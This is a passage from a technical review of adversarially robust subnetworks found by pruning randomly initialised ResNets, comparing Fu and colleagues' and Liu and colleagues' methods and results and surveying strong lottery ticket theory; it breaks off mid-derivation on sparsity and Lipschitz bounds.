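Fu and colleagues' main claim is that robust scratch tickets match or surpass adversarially trained networks "with comparable model sizes", where size means the number of weights in use. The claim compares a subnetwork of a large network with a complete smaller network, a convention that goes back to Ramanujan and colleagues. It does not extend to random and trained weights in the same architecture, and the ticket did worse than the trained network in both such comparisons above, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

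The comparison understates the ticket's advantage if the user wants to save storage, and overstates it if the user wants to save computing time. The seed and mask for ResNet-101 take up about 5 MB, whereas the dense ResNet-18 that the ticket beats needs about 45 MB. But a dense ResNet-101 needs about 7.6 billion multiplications per image and a ResNet-18 needs 1.8 billion, so the ticket is about four times as slow on hardware that cannot skip scattered zeros. On hardware that can skip them, the two networks need about the same number of multiplications.

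A stricter test compares a ticket with a dense network of the same design and number of weights. Liu and colleagues did this at a remaining ratio of 1 percent. They ran the published code of Fu and colleagues and adversarially trained narrow networks with about as many weights as the tickets. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, again under AutoAttack.

| Architecture | Robust scratch ticket, 1% of weights | Narrow dense network of similar size | Full dense network |
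|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.98% | 28.13% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-34 | 34.95% | 38.81% | 43.26% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.40% | 26.03% | 43.24% |

The ticket beat the narrow network for two of the three architectures. For ResNet-34, it also lost on CIFAR-100, 21.96 percent to 27.68 percent at a perturbation limit of 4/255. These tests put the tickets at a disadvantage, because 1 percent is far below the ratios that gave Fu and colleagues their best results, and using the same ratio in every layer leaves the first layer nearly empty. At extreme sparsity, the claim about comparable size therefore holds in some cases but not in general.

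### Initialization

Fu and colleagues tried four ways of drawing the random weights and found robust tickets with all of them. The signed Kaiming constant worked best, and they used it in most of their experiments.

The fixed weight size of $\sqrt{2/n}$, for a layer with $n$ inputs per neuron, keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers. If each weight is $\pm c$ with a random sign, the variance of a neuron's total input is $nc^2$ times the mean square of the incoming signals. The usual activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero, which halves the mean square. The variance stays the same from layer to layer if $nc^2/2 = 1$, which gives $c = \sqrt{2/n}$.

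Pruning upsets this balance because a neuron that keeps only a share $p$ of its inputs receives a weaker signal. Ramanujan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the weights by $\sqrt{1/p}$, which is 2.24 when 20 percent of the weights remain. The correction made no visible difference on CIFAR-10 but helped considerably on ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues argue that the exact size of the weights does not affect which class the network predicts, because batch normalization rescales the output of each convolutional layer and multiplying the last layer by a positive constant leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. The size does affect the search, since larger class scores change the gradients. When they also normalized the class scores, a ResNet-34 with 1 percent of its weights reached 45.01 percent robust accuracy with signed Kaiming constants and 45.06 percent with +1 and −1. This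 suggests that the advantage comes from giving all weights in a layer the same size, and that the particular size matters little.

The signed constant gave the most robust tickets, even though its equal-sized weights let an attacker shift first-layer neurons more before any search. Normally distributed weights with the same variance have an average absolute size about 20 percent smaller, which reduces the possible shift by the same proportion. Presumably, the signed constant makes good masks so much easier to find that the benefit outweighs the attacker's extra influence.

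### Sparsity patterns

In the main experiments, the search could delete any single weight. Fu and colleagues also tried structured pruning, in which the search had to delete rows within a kernel, whole kernels, or whole channels. A kernel is the small grid of weights, usually 3 by 3, that connects one input channel to one output channel. Row-wise and kernel-wise searches still found robust tickets, though less accurate ones, while the channel-wise search failed.

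How much information each kind of mask can hold helps explain this. The table applies the entropy formula for masks to a ResNet-18 with 20 percent of its weights remaining.

| Unit of deletion | Units in ResNet-18 | Capacity of the mask | Robust tickets found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 11.2 million | 8 million bits | Yes |
| Row of a kernel | 3.8 million | 2.8 million bits | Yes, with a loss |
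| Whole kernel | 1.4 million | 1 million bits | Yes, with a loss |
| Whole channel | 4,800 | 3,500 bits | No |

A kernel-wise mask can still hold about six times as much information as the CIFAR-10 training labels, while a channel-wise mask can hold only about 2 percent as much as the labels. Each surviving channel also keeps all of its random weights, so the search can only choose among a few thousand random filters and cannot change them.

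Removing filters reduces robustness even when training can adjust the remaining weights. Sehwag and colleagues removed half of the filters in an adversarially trained VGG-16 by magnitude and retrained the rest, and robust accuracy fell from 51 to 34.7 percent. Learning which filters to remove raised it to 38.0 percent. When the same method removed 90 percent of individual weights instead of whole filters, robust accuracy was 49.5 percent. A random network is at a greater disadvantage when it loses filters, because its remaining weights are not trained and cannot compensate.

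However, empty channels alone do not ruin a ticket. When Liu and colleagues let their search delete any individual weight, it emptied about 40 percent of the channels in one layer of a ResNet-34 at a remaining ratio of 1 percent. Random deletion would almost never empty even one. The surviving channels in that layer were still sparse inside, unlike those in a channel-wise ticket, which suggests that the main obstacle is the requirement that surviving channels stay whole.

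### The attack used in the search

Fu and colleagues got more robust tickets on CIFAR with PGD-7 than with a single-step attack. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a similar change by replacing ten-step PGD with a one-step attack that starts from the perturbation found in the previous epoch. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 45.06 to 40.77 percent for ResNet-34, and from 39.65 to 30.86 percent for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 lost only 0.38 points.

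Single-step attacks can also fail completely when weights are trainable. Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one step of size 8/255 from the unmodified image and got 0.00 percent robust accuracy under PGD. With a random starting point and a step of 10/255, they got 46.06 percent, but increasing the step to 16/255 reduced accuracy to 0.00 percent again. They call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the single-step attack, but PGD still finds adversarial examples easily. Fu and colleagues use a random start in their ImageNet search, as in the version that worked. Since a multi-step search did better on CIFAR, ResNet-101 may well contain tickets more robust than the one they found.

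Fu and colleagues also searched with larger perturbation limits, 12/255 and 16/255, and still found robust tickets. Raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 doubles the largest shift an attacker can cause in a first-layer neuron, so fewer connections contribute enough to withstand it. Lower accuracy at these limits is weak evidence of a problem specific to random weights, because trained networks lose accuracy too. When Wong and colleagues doubled the limit from 2/255 to 4/255 for their dense ResNet-50 on ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 43.46 to 30.28 percent and natural accuracy from 60.90 to 55.45 percent.

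## Pruning to one percent with binary weights

When Fu and colleagues' search kept 1 percent of the weights, it produced a ResNet-34 subnetwork with 34.95 percent robust accuracy, more than eight points below the dense network. Liu and colleagues built a search for this sparsity and reached 45.06 percent with the same architecture, even though every weight in their network is +1 or −1. They still used edge-popup and attacked the network at every step. They changed the weight values, how many weights each layer keeps, and the last step before the loss, where they normalize the class scores.

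ResNet-34 has 21,265,088 weights, so a 1 percent mask keeps about 213,000. On CIFAR-10 the search ran for 400 epochs against a ten-step PGD attack. Liu and colleagues set aside 2 percent of the training images to pick the best epoch. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which makes it less likely that masked gradients explain the results.

### Why the size of the weights does not matter

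Liu and colleagues can use weights of +1 and −1 because batch normalization cancels a layer's overall weight size. Suppose someone multiplies all the weights in a convolutional layer by a positive number $\alpha$. The layer's output $u$ becomes $\alpha u$, and the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that batch normalization computes grow by the same factor, so the normalized output is

$$\frac{\alpha u - \alpha\mu}{\alpha\sigma} = \frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

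Batch normalization cancels the factor $\alpha$ before the signal reaches the next layer. A standard ResNet has no batch normalization after its last layer, but that layer's bias terms start at zero and stay there, so all class scores are multiplied by $\alpha$ and the highest score remains the highest. ReLU preserves the scaling because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$.

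This argument only covers a factor that all the weights in a layer share. Normally distributed weights also differ in size within a layer, and batch normalization does not remove those differences. By this argument, ±1 weights are therefore equivalent to the signed Kaiming constant, but not to every other initialization. Even so, *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks* (2021) proves that pruning can make a random ±1 network approximate any target network as closely as desired. The random network has to be wider and deeper than the target, but only by a polylogarithmic factor.

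Binary weights save computation because a convolution with them needs no multiplications. With 128 input channels and 3-by-3 kernels, each output value depends on 1,152 weights, of which about 12 remain after pruning to 1 percent. Ordinary weights would take 12 multiplications and 12 additions, while ±1 weights take only the additions. Counting normalization and ReLU as well, Liu and colleagues estimate that binary weights eliminate 43 percent of the operations in such a block during inference. Getting the full benefit would require hardware that can skip the zeros scattered among the remaining weights.

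### How many weights each layer keeps

Fu and colleagues kept the same share of weights in every layer. Liu and colleagues instead make the number of weights kept in a layer, $m_i$, proportional to a power of the layer's size $n_i$:

$$m_i = c\,n_i^{\,p}, \qquad 0 \le p \le 1.$$

The constant $c$ sets the total number of weights kept. With $p = 1$, every layer keeps the same fraction of its weights, and with $p = 0$, every layer keeps the same number. If the rule assigns a layer more weights than it has, that layer is not pruned.

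For example, suppose a network has one layer of 1,728 weights and one of 1,000,000, and pruning keeps 1 percent of all its weights, or about 10,000. With $p = 0.5$, the square roots of the layer sizes are about 42 and 1,000, so the large layer keeps about 24 times as many weights as the small one.

| $p$ | Kept in the layer of 1,728 | Kept in the layer of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 (1%) | 10,000 (1%) |
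| 0.5 | 400 (23%) | 9,600 (0.96%) |
| 0.1 | 1,728 (100%) | 8,300 (0.83%) |

With $p = 0.1$, the formula would assign about 3,500 weights to the small layer, twice as many as it has. Keeping all 1,728 of its weights would use only a sixth of the budget, so preserving the small layer takes little away from the large one.

At one extreme, every layer keeps an equal share of its weights, which Liu and colleagues prove gives very nearly the largest number of possible masks. At the other, every layer keeps an equal number of weights, which maximizes an upper bound on the number of paths from input to output. The bound is the product of all the $m_i$, the number of weights kept in each layer, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. In tests of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is poor with equal shares when the network is very sparse, and with nearly equal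 numbers when it is less sparse.

| Weights kept | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.85% | 9.21% | 4.35% |
| 20% | 43.23% | 32.70% | 15.03% |
| 5% | 41.12% | 43.62% | 42.65% |
| 1% | 34.57% | 42.45% | 44.88% |
| 0.2% | 20.56% | 30.08% | 33.09% |

At 5 percent, the exact value of $p$ hardly matters, since every tested value from 0.2 to 0.8 gave between 43.6 and 43.9 percent. At 1 percent, lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.1 adds ten points.

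Applying the rule to the layer sizes of ResNet-34 shows how uneven the best allocation is. With $p = 0.1$ and 1 percent of the weights overall, the layers keep approximately these numbers:

| Layer | Weights | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1,728 | 1,728 | 100% |
| 64-channel convolution | 36,864 | 4,800 | 13% |
| 128-channel convolution | 147,456 | 5,600 | 3.8% |
| 256-channel convolution | 589,824 | 6,400 | 1.1% |
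| 512-channel convolution | 2,359,296 | 7,300 | 0.3% |
| Final classifier | 5,120 | 4,000 | 77% |

The search therefore leaves the first layer entirely random. One layer of 64 random filters evidently does little harm if the search can choose which of their outputs the later layers use.

The uneven allocation also leaves fewer masks to choose from. By the entropy formula, a 1 percent mask for ResNet-34 can hold about 1.72 million bits with equal shares and 1.47 million with $p = 0.1$. Accuracy still rises by ten points, so the number of available masks cannot be limiting the search at this sparsity.

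Work on networks with trained weights also supports uneven allocation. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, used gradient descent to learn each layer's share while pruning adversarially trained networks. At 99.9 percent sparsity, the learned shares for a VGG-16 favored the layers at the front and back. A competing method left only 2 of the 1,728 weights in the same network's first layer, and the network's accuracy fell to 10 percent, the level of guessing. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, deleted the smallest weights of a ResNet-18 until 1 percent remained and got 30.04 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When they used a simple formula to set a different share for each layer, this rose to 36.98 percent.

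### Normalizing the class scores

Multiplying the last layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted class, but it does change the search, because the loss depends on the gaps between the class scores (logits), which the softmax function turns into probabilities. With 512 inputs to the last layer, the signed Kaiming constant is $\sqrt{2/512} = 1/16$, so switching to weights of ±1 multiplies every logit by 16.

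Suppose there are two classes and the correct class leads by 0.5. Softmax gives it a probability of 0.62, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit has size 0.38. After the switch, the lead is 8, the probability is 0.9997, and the gradient is 0.0003. Although the gradient then passes back through weights that are 16 times larger, the signal reaching the earlier layers is about 70 times weaker than before. If the correct class trails by 0.5 instead, the gradient grows from 0.62 to almost 1, and the larger weights make the signal about 26 times stronger than before. As a result, the search takes huge steps on images the network gets wrong and is barely affected by those it gets right.

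Liu and colleagues fix this by adding another batch normalization layer between the last layer and the softmax. The added layer subtracts each logit's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation, so the factor of 16 cancels in the output and in the gradients that reach earlier layers. In a test with 1 percent of the weights kept and $p = 0.1$, adding this layer raised robust accuracy from 39.96 percent to 44.88 percent.

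The final normalization layer also makes the search less sensitive to the initial scores, which are random values between $-a$ and $a$. As $a$ ranged from 0.001 to 1, robust accuracy stayed between 44.41 and 45.06 percent with the layer, but varied between 31.04 and 41.01 percent without it. The best result with the layer was about four points higher than the best without it. Dense networks do not need the layer, because training can adjust the size of their weights. When Liu and colleagues added it to a dense full-precision ResNet-34, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 43.26 to 42.39 percent.

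### Where the improvement comes from

Liu and colleagues also ran their search with the signed Kaiming constant, which lets readers separate the effects of the changes. The four results below are for a ResNet-34 that keeps 1 percent of its weights.

| | Equal shares ($p = 1$) | Uneven shares ($p = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| No final normalization | 36.88% | 39.62% |
| Final normalization | 39.32% | 45.01% |

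The top left setting is close to Fu and colleagues' method and scores about two points higher than the 34.95 percent from their published code. Changing either the allocation or the final normalization alone improves robustness by between two and three points, and changing both improves it by eight. Replacing the signed constants with +1 and −1 then makes no real difference to robustness, but it makes the network more efficient to run.

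With equal shares and the final normalization, signed constants reached 39.32 percent and ±1 weights reached 30.62 percent. When normalization follows every layer, the common factor cancels in both the outputs and the score updates, so the two searches should behave identically if their scores start from the same values. Liu and colleagues started the scores differently for the two types, so the gap of almost nine points probably reflects the starting scores or chance. It also suggests that a search with nearly empty small layers is unstable.

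Uneven allocation makes less difference when the search uses clean images instead of attacked ones. In that search, Liu and colleagues' networks with ±1 weights had a natural accuracy of 93.99 percent with $p = 0.1$ and 89.03 percent with equal shares, a difference of about five points. The difference was 14 points in the corresponding robust search.

### Comparison with dense networks

Liu and colleagues compared their binary tickets with several alternatives under AutoAttack, at perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for CIFAR-100 and 2/255 for ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both the tickets and the subnetworks from Fu and colleagues keep 1 percent of the weights. The small dense networks have about as many weights as the tickets, but their weights are trained.

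| Network and data | Binary ticket | Dense | Dense, binary weights | Small dense | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 45.06% | 43.26% | 40.34% | 38.81% | 34.95% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 39.65% | 41.50% | 39.13% | 28.13% | 31.98% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 42.72% | 43.24% | 31.18% | 26.03% | 35.40% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 34.83% | 36.63% | 26.49% | 27.68% | 21.96% |
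| ResNet-34, ImageNet100 | 33.04% | 53.92% | 34.20% | 25.40% | 17.54% |

The binary ticket beats the full dense network only in the first row. It comes within two points in the other CIFAR tests, which is remarkable for a subnetwork with a hundredth of the weights and no trained values. Its natural accuracy, measured on unmodified images, is somewhat lower. On CIFAR-10, the dense ResNet-34 reaches 80.99 percent, while the paper gives 76.59 percent for the ticket. In *Robust-binary-random-networks*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues list 77.30 percent for the checkpoint they released with their code.

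The small dense network in the first row is a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues built two versions for ResNet-34. The one that scored 38.81 percent has only 6 channels in its early layers and 51 in its last ones. The other has 23 to 29 channels per layer and scored 42.01 percent with slightly fewer weights. The ticket beats the second version by about three points, compared with about six for the first. A network with trained weights evidently also performs worse when its first layers are too small.

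The ticket's lead over the dense network depends on how that network is trained. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss balances natural accuracy against robustness, the dense ResNet-34 reached 49.07 percent, four points above the ticket. Sparse networks with trained weights can also beat the ticket. FlyingBird, which deletes and restores connections during adversarial training, reached 45.86 percent with 1 percent of the weights.

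On ImageNet100, the ticket's robust accuracy is almost 21 points below the dense network's, and its natural accuracy is 58.94 percent compared with 78.98. Restricting weights to two values may be part of the reason, since a dense network trained with binary weights loses nearly as much. Having few weights also hurts, as the small dense network does worse than the ticket despite its full-precision weights. HYDRA, the pruning method of Sehwag and colleagues, kept 1 percent of the weights, trained them at full precision, and reached 43.18 percent robust accuracy. So a more robust network of this sparsity is possible on ImageNet100, but random ±1 weights did not provide one.

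The binary ticket's biggest advantage is storage. An ideal code for its mask takes about 184 kB, and the batch normalization means and variances add about 68 kB. The dense ResNet-34 needs 85 MB, and even a small dense network with about 200,000 weights needs about 800 kB.

### How certain the differences are

Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these comparisons, on the grounds that accuracy barely changed when they varied the starting scores. That test covers only one source of variation. With 10,000 test images, sampling alone gives each CIFAR-10 figure a standard error of about half a point. Zhao and Wressnegger pruned a ResNet-18 with trained weights to 1 percent and measured 45.58 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, with a spread of 0.27 points between runs. Other methods in the same test had spreads of up to 0.6 points. If random networks vary by similar amounts, the ten-point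 lead over Fu and colleagues' method is too large to be chance, the 1.8-point lead over dense adversarial training is probably real, and the 0.5-point deficit for ResNet-50 could be chance.

Liu and colleagues tested 49 combinations of sparsity and $p$ on the CIFAR-10 test set and used the best one in their main comparison. This biases their CIFAR-10 results slightly upward. They did not tune $p$ again for the other data sets. On CIFAR-100, $p = 0.1$ gave 34.83 percent and equal shares gave 26.32 percent, so the benefit of uneven allocation does not come from overfitting to one test set.

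The figures for Fu and colleagues' method are less certain. Piras and colleagues reran it on a ResNet-18 at 99 percent sparsity and got 15.16 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, less than half of what Liu and colleagues had measured. They had trouble reproducing the original results and fell short by around 15 points, so their figure probably understates the method. Piras and colleagues' benchmark does not include the binary tickets.

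### The best sparsity for robustness

When every layer was pruned equally, a rate of 0.8 gave the best robust accuracy, whereas Liu and colleagues cite 0.5 as the best rate for natural accuracy. This contrast is weak because the gap is only 0.38 points, and Liu and colleagues used different networks for CIFAR-10 and tested different rates from Ramanujan and colleagues. Ramanujan and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so they could not have found a peak at 0.8, and their best rate on ImageNet was 0.7. Liu and colleagues tested nothing between 0.5 and 0.8.

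The best sparsity depends even more on the allocation. When $p$ can vary, the highest robust accuracy at each pruning rate rises from 42.85 percent at 0.5 to 43.88 at 0.95 and 44.88 at 0.99, then drops to 40.97 at 0.995. The peak at 0.8 therefore seems to mark the point where equal shares begin to leave the small layers with too few weights, and it does not show how many weights a robust subnetwork needs.

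### Emptied channels

The ResNet-34 layer where the search emptied about 40 percent of the channels has 256 input and 256 output channels. If weights were deleted at random, an input channel would keep about 23 of its 2,304 weights, and the chance of it losing all 2,304 would be roughly one in ten billion.

The same clustering appears within single kernels. The layer has 65,536 kernels with nine weights each. A random mask would leave three weights in about eight kernels and would probably leave no kernel with four or more. In the learned mask, many kernels keep more than three weights, and a few keep all nine.

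The empty channels also match between consecutive layers of one residual block. The output channels that the mask empties in the first layer are mostly the same ones that it empties as inputs to the second, so it removes whole neurons. The edge-popup update probably explains this. A neuron with no incoming connections outputs zero, so the scores of its outgoing connections receive no gradient. If a neuron has no outgoing connections, its input does not affect the loss, so the scores of its incoming connections receive no gradient either. Without a gradient, these scores do not rise, and those of competing connections can overtake them.

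Liu and colleagues also found this pattern when they searched on clean images, so it is not a sign of robustness. It may still be useful, because a user can remove the empty channels from both layers and run smaller dense convolutions. In the block they examined, this would cut each layer's dense computation by about 40 percent without changing the output.

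## Why robust subnetworks should exist in random networks

In 2021, Fu and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether random networks contain robust subnetworks, and answered the question by experiment. Three proofs from 2020 already implied that they do, provided that some robust network exists and the random network is sufficiently larger than it. They show that, for any target network whose weights are within certain limits, some mask makes a larger random network compute almost the same function. If the target is robust, a close enough approximation of it is robust too.

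### The approximation theorems

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof. Their target $f$ is a fully connected ReLU network with $l$ layers of at most $d$ neurons. The random network has $2l$ layers, and its weights come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. If it is wide enough, then with high probability there is a mask $m$ for which the pruned network $g_m$ satisfies

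$$\sup_{\|x\|_2 \le 1} \|f(x) - g_m(x)\| \le \eta.$$

The supremum is the largest error over all inputs of length at most 1, so the bound holds for every such input and not just on average.

The required width was originally very large. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) and *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) independently reduced it within months. In the table, $\rho$ is the probability that the random network is unsuitable, and the first two widths omit smaller logarithmic factors.

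| Proof | Distribution of random weights | Width needed | Limits on the target's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | Uniform | $d^5 l^2/\eta^2$ | Spectral norm at most 1 in each layer, and every weight small |
| Orseau and colleagues | Density proportional to $1/\lvert w\rvert$ | $d^2 \log(dl/\eta)$ | Spectral norm at most 1, or a larger width without this limit |
| Pensia and colleagues | Uniform | $d \log(dl/\min\{\eta,\rho\})$ | Spectral norm at most 1 |

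The spectral norm is the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. It matters because each layer passes on the errors of the layers before it. If every layer can double an error, ten layers can multiply it by about a thousand.

Orseau and colleagues worked out an example for a target network with ten layers of 100 neurons, an error of 0.01 and a 1 percent chance of failure. The bound of Malach and colleagues requires up to $2 \cdot 10^{15}$ random neurons per target weight, while the bound of Orseau and colleagues requires 630, or 2,450 without the limit on the spectral norm. Even 630 is impractical, because by their formula the random network would have about 125,000 times as many weights as the target. The bound of Pensia and colleagues removes most of this excess, since the width and the number of weights grow only by a logarithmic factor. A single random network also works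 for every target of the given shape, with a different mask for each.

### Subset sums

The improvement comes from adding random weights together. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random network has the weights 0.62, −0.35, 0.17, −0.81 and 0.47. The closest single weight is 0.17, with an error of 0.13. But 0.17 + 0.47 − 0.35 = 0.29, an error of only 0.01. Five weights have 32 subsets, so there are far more sums to choose from than single weights.

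In general, $n$ random numbers have $2^n$ subset sums, and these crowd into an interval that grows much more slowly than $2^n$. With 20 numbers between −1 and 1, the closest single number typically misses the target by about 0.05. The best of the million or so subset sums misses by a few millionths. Each extra number doubles the count of sums and so roughly halves the error. George Lueker proved in 1998 that

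$$n \ge C \log \frac{2}{\min\{\eta,\rho\}}$$

uniform random numbers are enough, with probability at least $1-\rho$, to approximate every value between −0.5 and 0.5 to within $\eta$. Here $C$ is a constant.

A neural network can form these sums if it has an extra layer. To approximate one connection, which multiplies its input $x$ by $w$, Pensia and colleagues place a group of random neurons between the input and the output. Neuron $i$ has input weight $a_i$ and output weight $b_i$, so it contributes $b_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i x)$. For positive $x$, the neurons with negative $a_i$ output zero and the others contribute $a_i b_i x$. The mask keeps a subset of these others whose products $a_i b_i$ add up to nearly $w$. For negative $x$, it selects from the neurons with negative $a_i$ in the same way. Each layer of the target needs an extra layer, so the random network has to be twice as deep.

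A whole layer needs one such group for each of its $d$ inputs. The output neurons can share these groups because each neuron has its own connections to them and can keep a different subset. Sharing reduces the width from about $d^2 \log(1/\eta)$ to about $d \log(1/\eta)$.

The width cannot shrink much further. Specifying any $d \times d$ weight matrix to precision $\eta$ takes on the order of $d^2 \log(1/\eta)$ bits, and a mask holds at most one bit per random weight. Pensia and colleagues use this count to prove that a random two-layer network needs a width of at least order $d \log(1/\eta)$ for pruning to approximate every linear target.

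The construction was also tested on a trained two-layer MNIST network with 97.19 percent natural accuracy. For each of the network's 397,000 weights, an optimization program searched about 21 random numbers for the subset that best approximated the weight. The resulting network used 3.7 million random numbers, about nine per weight, and matched the original's accuracy.

All of this depends on being able to delete individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that deleting whole neurons from a random two-layer network is only about as powerful as leaving the first layer random and training the second. Neither approach can efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron. This is consistent with the failure of Fu and colleagues' channel-wise search, although the theorem covers only shallow, fully connected networks.

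### Convolutions, attention and coarse weights

The robustness experiments use convolutional networks. Da Cunha, Natale and Viennot (2022), in *Proving the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that pruning can make a random convolutional network approximate any smaller one, and that making the random network larger by a logarithmic factor is again enough. Burkholz (2022), in *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets*, extended the theory to residual connections, which ResNets use, and to almost any activation function.

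Extending the proof to transformers took longer because attention compares inputs by taking inner products of two vectors, the query and the key. A separate matrix produces each vector, and deleting entries from a single random matrix is not enough to approximate an arbitrary one. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that the two matrices appear only as a product. The random network therefore has two matrices with which to approximate the single matrix given by the target's product, so the subset-sum argument works without an extra layer. With input dimension $d$ and $H$ attention heads, the random network needs a hidden dimension of order $d \log(H d^{3/2}/\eta)$. The result extends to whole transformers without normalization layers.

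The distribution of the weights is a more serious mismatch with the experiments. The theorem of Pensia and colleagues also covers normally distributed weights, but it does not cover the signed Kaiming constant or weights of ±1, which gave the most robust tickets. Sums of ±1 are whole numbers, so adding more of them does not increase precision. *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks* handles this by adding layers. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) gives the earlier paper's bounds as a depth of order $l \log(dl/\eta)$ and a width of order $d \log^2(dl/\eta)$. Its own theorem treats weights on an evenly spaced grid, where a depth of $2l$ is enough and the subnetwork can match the target exactly if the target's weights lie on the same grid.

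### From approximation to robustness

Pensia and colleagues mention adversarial examples as something pruning algorithms will have to handle. Their theorem already applies directly to such examples, because its error bound holds for every input in a region, including the ones an attacker would choose.

Take an image $x$ with correct class $c$, and suppose the target network keeps a margin of at least $\gamma$ on every image $z$ that the attacker may use:

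$$f_c(z) - f_k(z) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

Suppose also that the pruned network $g$ matches each of the target's logits to within $\eta$ on all those images. The correct logit can then be at most $\eta$ lower than the target's, and a wrong one at most $\eta$ higher, so

$$g_c(z) - g_k(z) \ge \big(f_c(z) - \eta\big) - \big(f_k(z) + \eta\big) \ge \gamma - 2\eta.$$

If $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the pruned network keeps a margin of at least 0.1, so no permitted perturbation changes its predicted class. On a test set, the pruned network's robust accuracy is at least the share of images on which the target's worst-case margin exceeds $2\eta$. This bound holds against any attack, so masked gradients cannot explain such a subnetwork's robustness.

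An error bound that held only on average would not be enough, because the attacker looks for the worst image in the region, and the average error can be small even if the error on that image is large. For example, Malach and colleagues' result on deleting whole neurons bounds the expected squared loss over the data, so this derivation does not work for it.

The argument needs two adjustments before it applies to real images. First, the theorems assume inputs of length at most 1, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and can have a length of up to 55. Scaling the input of a ReLU network without bias terms scales its output by the same factor, so an error of 0.2 on all images requires an error of about 0.0036 on inputs of length 1. The width depends on the logarithm of the error, and this changes that logarithm by only $\ln 55 \approx 4$.

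Second, a trained network usually has layers with spectral norms above 1. Dividing each layer by its norm changes no predictions, but it shrinks the margins by the product of all the norms. With ten layers of norm 5, the margins shrink by a factor of almost ten million, and the error has to shrink with them. This adds about 16 to the logarithm, which is already about 16 in Orseau and colleagues' example network, so the random network would have to be about twice as wide. That is feasible in theory, although the extra width grows with depth.

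### What the theorems leave open

The theorems guarantee a robust subnetwork for a task only if some target network of a given size is already robust on that task. They also give no way to obtain the target. Kumar and colleagues call it a proof artifact that is unknown in practice, and note that identifying one is NP-hard.

The random network also has to be larger than its target, so the theorems don't imply that a random ResNet-18 would match an adversarially trained ResNet-18. At 21 random numbers per target weight, as in the MNIST test, the 11.17 million weights of a ResNet-18 could imitate a target with roughly half a million. Fu and colleagues' ticket did better than that, coming within about two points of the full trained network. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they concern random networks that can imitate every target of a given shape, whereas a search has to find only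 one good classifier, which need not resemble any smaller network.

The theorems also don't explain why tickets can be so sparse. In the subset-sum construction, the sum of several random weights approximates each target weight, so the subnetwork has more weights than the network it imitates. The binary tickets with 1 percent of a ResNet's weights were more robust than trained dense networks of about the same size, which is a stronger result than this theory predicts.

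The largest gap is that proving a good subnetwork exists does not give an efficient way to find it. Orseau and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies the best mask. Malach and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every data distribution, because such an algorithm would also solve a learning problem thought to be intractable. This worst-case result does not rule out a search that works well on natural images. The explicit method is also slow, even when the target network is known. Imitating an MNIST network that trains in minutes took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

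Edge-popup does not solve subset-sum problems, and the theorems do not guarantee that it finds a good mask. Pensia and colleagues ran edge-popup on MNIST networks built like the construction in their proof and on ordinary wide networks with about as many weights. Accuracy depended noticeably on the architecture, although by their reasoning the two kinds should have similar capacity to approximate a target.

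*Double-Scoring* contains more direct evidence that edge-popup misses good masks. In its FashionMNIST test at 95 percent sparsity, edge-popup's subnetworks had a natural accuracy of 60.6 percent. Movement pruning learns a mask while it trains the weights. When Christopherson and colleagues kept only that mask and reset the weights to the same random values, natural accuracy averaged 71.9 percent. Movement pruning's results varied by about seven points between runs, but the random networks evidently contained better subnetworks than the ones edge-popup found. One likely reason edge-popup missed them is that it needs layer-by-layer remaining ratios, which the existence theorems do not supply.

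### Does sparsity itself make a network robust?

A separate argument tries to derive robustness from sparsity directly. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. If the gap between two logits changes slowly, an attacker needs a large perturbation to close it. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, start from an earlier theorem which guarantees that the prediction stays the same as long as

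$$\|\delta\|_p \le \min_{k \ne c} \frac{g_c(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g_c - g_k$ near $x$. They then bound this constant by the size of the weights:

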